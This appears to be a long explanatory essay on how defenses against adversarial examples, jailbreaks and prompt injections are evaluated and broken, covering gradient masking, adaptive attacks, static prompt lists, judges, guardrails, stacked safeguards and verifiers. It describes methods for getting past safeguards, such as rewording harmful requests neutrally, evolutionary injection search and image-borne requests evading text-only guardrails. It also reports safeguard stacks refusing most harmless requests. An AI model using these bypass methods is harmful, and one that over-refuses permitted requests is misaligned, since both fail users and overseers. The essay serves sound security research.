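Without the defense, the loss rises as the input increases, so PGD increases the input. Starting at 0.50 with steps of 0.02, it reaches 0.58 after four steps and finds an error. With rounding, every input between 0.475 and 0.525 gives the same output, so the slope of the loss there is zero and PGD stays at 0.50 however many steps it takes. The evaluator then reports that the input is robust.

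The classifier still mislabels everything above 0.575, an eighth of the permitted range. Checking five evenly spaced points from 0.40 to 0.60 is enough to find the error at 0.60. Rounding removed only a few of the errors but all of the information that PGD uses to find them, an effect called *gradient masking*.

Checking a few points works when the input is one number but seldom when it is 3,072, so attackers rely on gradients. They can get around the rounding by ignoring it when they compute the slope. The classifier underneath still has a useful slope at 0.50, and following it moves the input to 0.58, which rounds to 0.60 and produces the error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced a general version of this method. The attacker runs the defense as usual to get its output, but replaces the part that has no useful gradient with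 a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

### Ten detectors, 2017

Some early defenses tried to detect adversarial examples instead of labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten such detectors from seven papers. They first used a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector had caught 99% of the adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary pictures.

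"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" tailored an adaptive attack to each of ten detectors and defeated them all. Five of the detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

One of the ten detectors worked on one dataset for a reason that didn't carry over to another. It relied on a statistical difference between ordinary pictures and adversarial examples in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the edges of the pictures. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a frame whose outer pixels are almost always exactly zero, and standard attacks changed those pixels slightly. An attacker who leaves the edges alone should therefore escape detection. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures have no such empty frame, the difference vanished.

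### Nine defenses, 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods held up against an attacker with full access to the model, and none offered a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. Attacks adapted to these seven defenses broke six completely and one partially.

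They distinguished three ways in which a defense can spoil the gradient:

| Gradient problem | Example | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Random | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change in color leaves the row unchanged, so the encoding's slope is zero or undefined, as with rounding.

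The second defense randomly resizes each picture and randomly pads its edges, so a gradient computed for one random choice is a poor guide to the next. The designers had tried an attack on a small fixed set of choices and dismissed a broader one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues broke the defense by averaging the gradient over fresh random choices during the attack.

PixelDefend uses a second neural network to clean a picture step by step before classifying it. A gradient traced back through so many steps can shrink to zero. Since the cleaned picture closely resembles the original, the attackers computed the gradient as if the cleaning left the picture unchanged.

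Gradient masking often leaves visible signs. One sign is that an attacker who can see inside the model does worse than one who can't, even though the extra access should never hurt. This happened when the designers combined thermometer encoding with other training: the model was 80% accurate under their own full-access attack but only 67% accurate on adversarial examples made for a different model. Another sign is that random guessing finds errors where the gradient search finds none. An attack can still be too weak when these signs are absent, so its strength needs a separate test.

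The two defenses without masking held up. One was *adversarial training*, in which developers run an attack during training and teach the model to label the results correctly, and the other was a closely related method. Adversarial training had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of about 8/255, which was lower than some of the accuracies claimed for defenses that failed.

### Thirteen defenses, 2020

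After these results, designers could no longer easily publish a defense without trying to break it themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences and got around all of them. They write that almost all thirteen had been tested with adaptive attacks. This slightly overstates the number, since by their own descriptions four of the papers contained no such analysis. The designers of the other nine had tried to break their own defenses and failed.

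One of the nine is a detector called The Odds are Odd. A classifier gives each label a score and picks the label with the highest score. The detector measures the gap between that score and the others, adds random noise to the picture, and measures the gap again. If the gap has shrunk too much, the detector flags the picture as adversarial.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that noise cuts an ordinary picture's lead from 8 to 7. PGD raises the loss as high as it can, so its picture might have a huge lead for the wrong label, perhaps 30, which noise cuts to 15. Other attacks look for the smallest alteration and stop just after the label changes, so their pictures might have a lead of 0.1, which noise turns into a deficit of 6. The detector catches both kinds because their leads drop much more than the ordinary picture's.

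The designers knew that noise was the difficulty, so they tested a version of PGD that averaged over it. This makes the wrong label hold up better under noise, but the attack still aims to give that label an enormous lead over the others, which noise can still reduce a lot. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture with another label and altered the target picture until its scores matched the ordinary picture's. The wrong label then had a lead of ordinary size, and noise affected it roughly as it would in an ordinary picture. The designers had reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. It caught 17% of these score-matching attacks, and none once the attackers also averaged over the noise.

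Mixup Inference failed differently. It blends the input with 15 randomly chosen pictures, one at a time, in proportions of 60% to 40%, and averages the classifier's answers. The designers' adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the altered pictures. But none of those runs included the blending, and averaging several failed attempts is unlikely to produce a success. The defense's accuracy was about 57% against this attack and 63.4% against one not adapted to the defense. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in the attack and averaged the *gradients* at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the same classifier's 42.5% without blending.

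Both teams used what they knew about their defense, so their attacks fit the usual definition of "adaptive". But that definition covers only what the attacker knows and doesn't guarantee a good search. To somebody who wrote both the attack and the defense, the results of a bad search look the same as those of a robust defense. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for any of the thirteen defenses, only a better choice among existing ones.

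Some of the other defenses took little insight to break. One trains a group of models to disagree with one another. Its designers had tested it with only ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), each a tenth of the largest change allowed to the picture. Starting from the original picture, PGD can reach that limit in ten steps only if every step goes in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell from 48% to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, and to 7% with three attempts per picture. A different kind of attack succeeded on the remaining pictures.

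Another defense, based on error-correcting codes, reportedly had an accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. This is impossible because an attacker who can move every color value by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any picture into the same uniform gray. The classifier has to give that gray picture a single label, which is right for only about one picture in ten when there are ten equally common labels. The designers had presented the drop in accuracy at larger budgets as evidence that they were not relying on gradient masking. At the usual budget of about 8/255, a better attack cut the accuracy from 57% to under 5%.

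A weak attack can also make the defense worse. Adversarial training teaches a model to resist whatever attack the developers run during training, so if that attack misses the worst alterations, the model never learns from them. ME-Net, which randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the picture, had a robust accuracy of 32% when combined with adversarial training, while the same network scored over 40% with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because the attack used in training didn't account for the random deletions.

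### What standard attacks fixed

Many of these failures came from poor settings, and a standard attack can prevent those. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings for the user to choose.

The first two are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, so the user doesn't have to guess the right size. They use different losses. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probability the classifier assigns to the right label. If the right label's score is 100 points ahead of the only alternative, this probability differs from 1 by about 10<sup>−44</sup>. A computer normally stores it as exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. Dividing all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions,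 but it lowers the probability to 73% and makes the gradient nonzero again. Croce and Hein found a published defense on which PGD failed for this reason. Their alternative loss is the right label's lead divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it.

The third attack searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so it can find errors where gradient masking stops the others.

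A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters when attacks succeed on different pictures. If one attack fools a classifier on 30 of 100 pictures and another fools it on 30 different ones, reporting only one of the attacks gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but the right figure is at most 40%.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the ultimate attack.

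RobustBench turned this into a public leaderboard. Its organizers fix the budget, rerun the evaluation themselves, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks. They also exclude defenses with zero gradients, random components, or a search procedure that runs each time the model classifies a picture. Croce and colleagues explain that no standard attack works reliably on such defenses. The exclusions largely match the three kinds of gradient problem from 2018. They make the leaderboard's claims narrower and therefore more believable, but they cover only the problems researchers already knew about.

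### The easy regime of a fixed attack

Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal "no-free-lunch" principle that for any attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. Once a field settles on one attack, designers keep the ideas that raise their score against it. An idea can raise the score by removing errors or by steering the attack's four searches away from them, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

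There was evidence of this limit from the start. AutoAttack was tested on four of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. On two of those four, it only partly succeeded, while the hand-built attacks succeeded completely. It also couldn't be applied directly to many of the thirteen, such as those that detect adversarial examples.

A recent and much larger failure comes from *dummy classes*. A classifier for ten labels normally has ten scores, but a dummy-class defense has twenty because each real label gets a partner, such as "dummy cat" for "cat". The developers train the model to label ordinary cat pictures "cat" and adversarial versions of them "dummy cat". In use, the program translates "dummy cat" back to "cat", so either answer is correct.

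AutoAttack's searches try to raise another score above the score for "cat". Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the scores are 5 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "dummy cat". The training has made "dummy cat" the easiest score to raise, so the search pushes it to 6. The attack has now reached its goal by the usual standard, but the final answer is still "cat". The attack would cause a wrong answer only if it raised "dog" above both "cat" and "dummy cat", which its goal does not require.

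Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, built an attack that pushes down both harmless scores at once and concentrates on whichever is currently higher. They tested it on three versions of the defense, which combine dummy classes with different kinds of adversarial training:

| Version (CIFAR-10, budget 8/255) | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, DAWA |
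|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different figures for the first version, but the gap is still about 30 points. More computing power would probably not have solved AutoAttack's problem, since it already took 4,900 steps and DAWA surpassed its result on the first version within three.

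The ranking also changed. Of the three versions, MART looks weakest under AutoAttack but is strongest under DAWA. Someone who chose the version with the best score on AutoAttack, the standard test, would have picked the one that DAWA, the better attack, breaks most often.

All three conditions for an easy regime hold here. The structural worst case consists of alterations that lead to a wrong *real* label. AutoAttack gives many of them no weight because its search stops at the dummy, yet the reported robust accuracy covers them anyway. Yu and colleagues describe the defense as exploiting a known weakness of standard evaluations. But its designers presented it as a way to ease the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures. Someone with only that aim could have arrived at the same design, so the scores can't show whether the designers meant to exploit the weakness.

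### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack remains a good test for the kind of defense it was designed for. When Croce and colleagues described the leaderboard, the top CIFAR-10 model, from 2021, labeled 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best attack anyone had tried. The difference of 0.02 points suggests that a hand-built attack would barely lower the measured accuracy of adversarially trained models like this one. With dummy classes the difference was as much as 29 points, so robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack can be far too high for other kinds of defense.

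Even at 66.56%, an attacker could fool the best available model on about a third of the pictures, in a task with ten labels and tiny images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust models have come closer to ordinary ones in accuracy, but a substantial gap remains, especially on CIFAR-100, which is harder and has 100 labels. It also describes RobustBench as still the most widely used standard benchmark. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call even this "toy" problem largely unsolved and add that many evaluations of defenses still lack rigor.

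Commercial products also have this weakness. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered pictures using ordinary PGD on publicly available image models, then showed them to six commercial AI models that accept images. Attacks meant to make these models misidentify people or overlook sexual content succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, without access to the models' internals.

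## Fixed prompt lists and jailbreak defenses

A *jailbreak* is a request worded so that a language model gives an answer its developer wants it to refuse. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, puts instructions into an email, web page or other text that the model reads while working for the user, hoping the model will follow them. This can do real damage if the model can send emails or make payments. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

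Researchers often test defenses against these attacks on a *static test set*, a fixed list of attacks or prompts collected before the defense existed. This involves no search for attacks on the new defense, whereas the designers of image classifiers ran at least a weak search against each one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider static testing worse than image-classifier testing was a decade earlier.

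Suppose a developer trains a small filter on several thousand published injections mixed with harmless text. The filter learns whatever separates the two, which may be only that published injections sound urgent and address the AI directly. Injections in a test list drawn from the same sources share those features, so the filter does well on them. It does worst on an injection that reads like routine office email, which has none of the features it learned to flag. The test list doesn't include such messages, so a good score on it doesn't show that the filter "stops prompt injection."

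Static lists also become easier for models to pass as they age. A prompt usually gets onto a list because it worked on an earlier model, and developers then train newer models to refuse it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) reports that researchers used intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data were obsolete within two years.

### Twelve defenses, 2025

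Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses of four kinds:

| Kind | How it works | Success rate of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that mark untrusted text, repeat the user's request or discourage harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training | Trains the model further on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tried; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
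| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: over 80% |

The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker substituted for the user's. Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defense's original test tasks, so the rates they measured are not comparable across defenses.

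They used four kinds of search. The first followed gradients, as in attacks on image classifiers. In the second, a language model proposed prompts and learned from the results through reinforcement learning. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising prompts in a pool. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the researchers chose the searches they thought most likely to work, so they didn't test any defense with all four. They also checked the successful attacks by hand.

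The gap between the static attack and the evolutionary search is widest for the two prompting defenses tested on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where a model uses tools such as email and a calendar. The static attack, a single fixed template from AgentDojo, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the static attack's success rate depends heavily on which model the defense protects. Each cell below gives the success rate of the static attack, followed by that of the evolutionary search.

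| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% | 4% / 99% |
| PIGuard | 0% / 71% | 0% / 49% | 1% / 61% | 0% / 64% |
| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% | 0% / 84% |

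The 1% is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On GPT-5 Mini, the template never worked, even with no defense. Testing Spotlighting with the template on GPT-5 Mini alone could therefore have produced a perfect score even if the defense did nothing. Against the search, Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%, so it helps somewhat but is still weak.

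PIGuard held up best of the filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, compared with 74% without a defense.

The human attackers, as a group, did better than the evolutionary search. Both attacked the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares hundreds of people with a single run of a program, and the best individual who tried all 29 reached 75%. Most individual submissions failed. On one task with a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defense and 0.4% succeeded with it, so a defense that people eventually break can still require many more attempts.

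Nasr and colleagues left out systems such as CaMeL, which plan the model's actions before reading any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so most of the attacks would have been certain to fail against them. Such systems work only for some tasks, but the study left them out, so its results are evidence only about defenses that rely on a model to recognize or ignore an attack.

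Later tests support this. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks against nine defense configurations to try to make a model reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that worked used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Code can look for a known secret, but nobody can write a comparable check for every kind of harmful advice.

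### The prompts

A static test of jailbreaks usually starts from a collection of harmful requests. AdvBench, one of the most influential, contains 520 short requests written in 2023 for a paper on attacks. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) notes that models with safety training refused nearly all of them from the start, unless the researchers added an attack. That suited the original paper, because the attack made the test difficult. Other researchers later used the requests without attacks to test the much broader claim that models refuse harmful requests in general.

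The collection also contains many near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that over 45% of the requests have a near-identical partner. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school math problems. A model that refuses one request in a group of near-copies will probably refuse the others, so 520 refusals are much weaker evidence than refusals of 520 different requests would be. HarmBench, a newer collection, has fewer duplicates, at 16% of its requests under the looser threshold.

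Golchin and Wetter also argue that the requests use obviously harmful wording that a real criminal would avoid. They had a language model rewrite the requests in neutral language, sometimes moving them to a fictional setting, while keeping the harmful aim. Across ten models, the original AdvBench requests got harmful answers 3.86% of the time on average, and the rewritten ones 87.54%. For HarmBench, the average was 10.55% before rewriting and 79.10% afterward. They conclude that models respond mainly to sinister wording rather than harmful intent.

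Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a fictional setting can make a model more willing to answer regardless of the request's wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared otherwise identical AdvBench requests with and without trigger words. Without them, refusals stayed at 100% in one test and fell only from 66% to 59% in another, so trigger words alone probably explain little of the jump. The criticism of the collections still holds, because they contain almost no disguised requests, and models that refused the originals answered most of the disguised versions.

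Small collections also give imprecise results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%. Many papers use even fewer prompts, sometimes only 40 or 50 from a larger collection, and don't properly explain how they were chosen, so a reader can't tell whether the selection favors the method. The interval covers only new prompts of the same kind, most of which are short, single messages in English, so it doesn't apply to long conversations or requests in other languages.

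Small technical choices can matter as much as the prompts. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on one model with several reasonable settings, such as different ways of formatting the conversation or storing the model's numbers. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, but fell to 47% without the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. A designer who compares a new defense with an older paper's figures could therefore report an improvement that comes entirely from different settings.

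### The judges

A single study may produce many thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model, called a *judge*, decide whether each one is harmful. A judge is itself a method with a test suite. Its designers typically compare its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of ordinary answers, and the two agree closely. But attacks can produce garbled, evasive or half-finished answers that look quite different from those in the set.

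*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on answers that four open models gave under five attacks. People labeled 6,642 of the answers. On a balanced subset, half harmful and half harmless, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to answers that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labeled only those to save labor. This removed the plain refusals, which any judge can recognize, so the judges' accuracy over all answers would be higher. The sample is still the right one for checking reported successes, since a success is by definition an answer that some judge flagged. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful.

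These mistakes inflate the measured success of some attacks more than others. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any of the answers, so one false alarm can turn a failed attack into a success. In one comparison, best-of-N ranked as the strongest attack before false alarms were corrected for and the weakest afterward.

False alarms make a defense look worse than it is, while the other faults in these tests make it look better. But judges also miss harmful answers. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) had a person label 618 answers, most of which their automated judge had found difficult. The person labeled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 in the automated labels. Correcting for a judge's errors requires knowing whether it overcounts or undercounts harmful answers for the particular attack and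 model.

These errors are unlikely to explain the results for the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand. Also, an attack on AgentDojo succeeds only if the model takes a specific action, such as sending a certain email, and a program can check whether it did.

### Who did the refusing

A *guardrail* is a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the model. When a system with a guardrail refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the guardrail or the model, but most papers report only total refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, point out that evaluators can separate the two without extra testing. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the request never reaches the model, so evaluators can count the guardrail's refusals by counting those messages.

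They did this for one text guardrail in front of two open models, using 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and attack:

| What the guardrail reads | Refusals by the guardrail | Refusals by the model | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request is in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
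| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first row shows the simplest kind of structural worst case, in which a guardrail that reads only text cannot read images. In a related test, it blocked all 100 plainly worded harmful requests when they arrived as text and none when the same words arrived as images. A guardrail that could also read images blocked 99 in each format. A text-only test set can't reveal this difference.

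The situation in the third row can't occur in real use, because the guardrail would have to see the request the attacker has hidden. It arises when a test program stores the original request next to the disguised one and passes the original to the guardrail by mistake. The attack success rate then falls to 1%, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail reads what the attacker sent. Zhang and colleagues examined several public test programs and found that this mistake would be easy to make. They don't claim it is common, and the only inflated result they identify is one of their own measurements.

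The guardrail's share also doesn't measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused the same requests without it. To measure that, evaluators need to compare results with and without the guardrail. In the realistic setting, adding the guardrail lowered the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of four comparisons. In the faulty test, where the guardrail could read the hidden request, the apparent reduction was 38 to 59 points, or three to six times as large.

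### Stacking defenses

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two safeguards each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. In general, if they let through shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)),

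where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With 10% each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, the second safeguard adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023 with weak safety training. Their main attack, which builds fluent prompts, succeeded 74% of the time without safeguards. A guard model, a separate language model trained to recognize harmful requests and answers, reduced this to 3%. Of the other six safeguards, one reduced it to 65%, and the rest made no measurable difference.

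One of those six was a filter that blocks text a language model finds improbable. It blocked every prompt that ended in gibberish, a well-known kind of attack, but none of 100 fluent prompts. It could therefore have earned a perfect score on a long list of gibberish attacks. Even the guard model's result depended on the attack. A second attack got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort.

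Testing the safeguards separately gave too optimistic a picture of the whole stack. Tested individually, the six safeguards other than the guard model all failed on the same 47% of requests, suggesting that 47% of attacks would get through the six combined. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six as one system, 57% got through, which was still fewer than the 65% that got past the best of the six alone. The guard model alone let through 3%, and adding the other six made no measurable difference.

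The experiment can't show whether the safeguards share a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. The attack tended to get past different safeguards on the same requests, but two separate runs against a model with no safeguards also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation.

The full stack refused 83% of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones, while the unprotected model refused 8%. The full stack also refused 398 of 400 requests in a second collection, designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. It would still get a nearly perfect score on a test suite with only harmful requests.

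### Old attacks on new models

Nasr and colleagues state that they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defense can be broken, not how much effort it takes. One could object that few real attackers would put in that much effort, and they acknowledge that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers.

Their own figures weaken the objection, however. The evolutionary search could try up to 800 prompts per task, but its successful attacks against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14. The highest median for any combination of model and defense was 110. These medians exclude the tasks on which the search failed, and each attempt required a strong language model to write the prompt. Still, most people with a reason to try could make a few dozen attempts.

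Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar but weaker results in *AutoDojo*, where the attacker had only a few attempts and learned only whether each injection had worked, not which defense it faced. Papers on language models often call such attacks "adaptive" because they respond to feedback, but an attacker with full knowledge of the defense would be stronger. Of five defenses that kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, four let more of the adaptive attacks through. With PIGuard, the success rate rose from 0% to 28%. The exception was Progent, which limits what actions the model may take. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also found a moderate gap between static and feedback-driven attacks. The strongest static attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest feedback-driven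 attack 41.8%.

The models themselves have also improved. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful only if at least four of five judges from different companies agreed that it was.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
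| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search, guided by the model's answers | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The static templates, which use devices such as codes and role-play, almost always failed in about 47,000 attempts on each of the two models. This is good evidence that copying an old jailbreak from the internet no longer works on them, which matters because copying requires no skill. The low success rates for tree search are evidence of more general resistance, since those prompts were new. They aren't comparable with the success rates above 90% against the twelve defenses, which came from stronger attackers and mostly from different tasks.

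The near-zero static rates don't measure how well the models resist attacks outside the list. Opus 4.8 was 50 times as vulnerable to tree search as to the templates, and Fable 5 more than 100 times. The tree-search figures are themselves lower bounds, because Franco's attackers were fairly small open models working without human experts. But he tested the models without the extra filters and monitoring that a commercial product may have.

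Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from returning empty responses, which it did for almost half of the prompts from the tree search and the persuasive rewordings, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among prompts that got an answer, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.7% on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The success rates also depend on how many judges must agree. If all five had to, the combined rate for rewording and tree search would fall from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8 and from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1.

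Progress on one version may not carry over to the next. A single persuasive rewording worked about 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on the older Fable 5. Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase. He considers the direction of the change reliable but not its exact size.

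## Neural-network verifiers and the instances they are given

When an attack on a neural network fails, the network may be robust or the search may have been poor. Researchers build verifiers to determine which. A verifier reasons about all the permitted inputs at once, so it can prove that no attack within the limits would succeed.

A test case for a verifier, which researchers call an *instance*, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The most common property is that the network keeps the right label for every version of a picture within a perturbation budget ε. If x* is the original picture and f(x) is the right label's lead over its closest rival, the property is

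f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε.

A verifier can report that the property holds or that it is violated, or it can stop or run out of time without a result. If it reports a violation, it should supply a *counterexample*, an input that violates the property. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that the property holds usually comes with nothing to check.

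A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares proven is true, and *complete* if it proves every true property. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that never declares a property proven is sound and one that declares every property proven is complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack also becomes a complete verifier if its user treats a failed search for a counterexample as proof. Tests of robust accuracy do this, so they are complete but not sound.

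Some verifiers are sound and complete for certain kinds of network, but only with unlimited time. PyRAT's makers write in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that their tool will always reach a true-or-false result "given enough time". In practice, users need to know how often a verifier reaches a result within the time limit.

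### Bounds and splits

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs). A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) starts with a network that computes max(0, 2x + 1). If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between 1 and 3, so the output is always 2x + 1. If x lies between −2 and −1, then 2x + 1 is always negative, so the output is always 0. In both cases the sign of 2x + 1 is fixed and the output is a linear function of x, which a verifier can handle exactly. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 can be negative or positive.

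*Bound propagation* carries such ranges through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input x and two neurons, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and its output is y = 1.5 − a − b. The property to verify is that y is never negative.

| Range of x | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on y | True minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
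| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the first row, both signs are settled and the bound is exact. In the second, both are unsettled, and the bound of −0.5 assumes that a and b are both 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The property is true, but this bound doesn't prove it. In the last two rows, the verifier splits the range at zero. Both signs are settled in each half, and the two bounds of 0.5 together prove the property for the whole range.

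Tighter bounds can sometimes make a split unnecessary. CROWN, a popular method, encloses each unsettled neuron's output between sloped lines instead of constants. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which proves that y is at least 0.5. A refinement, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible. In larger networks, the error from many unsettled neurons accumulates, and even these bounds are often too loose.

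The verifier then has to split the problem in two, bound each part, and split again wherever the bound fails. This procedure is called branch and bound. One split was enough in the example because both neurons depend on the sign of x. In general, each unsettled neuron has two cases of its own, so splitting on *k* neurons can produce 2<sup>k</sup> cases, which is over a billion for 30 neurons.

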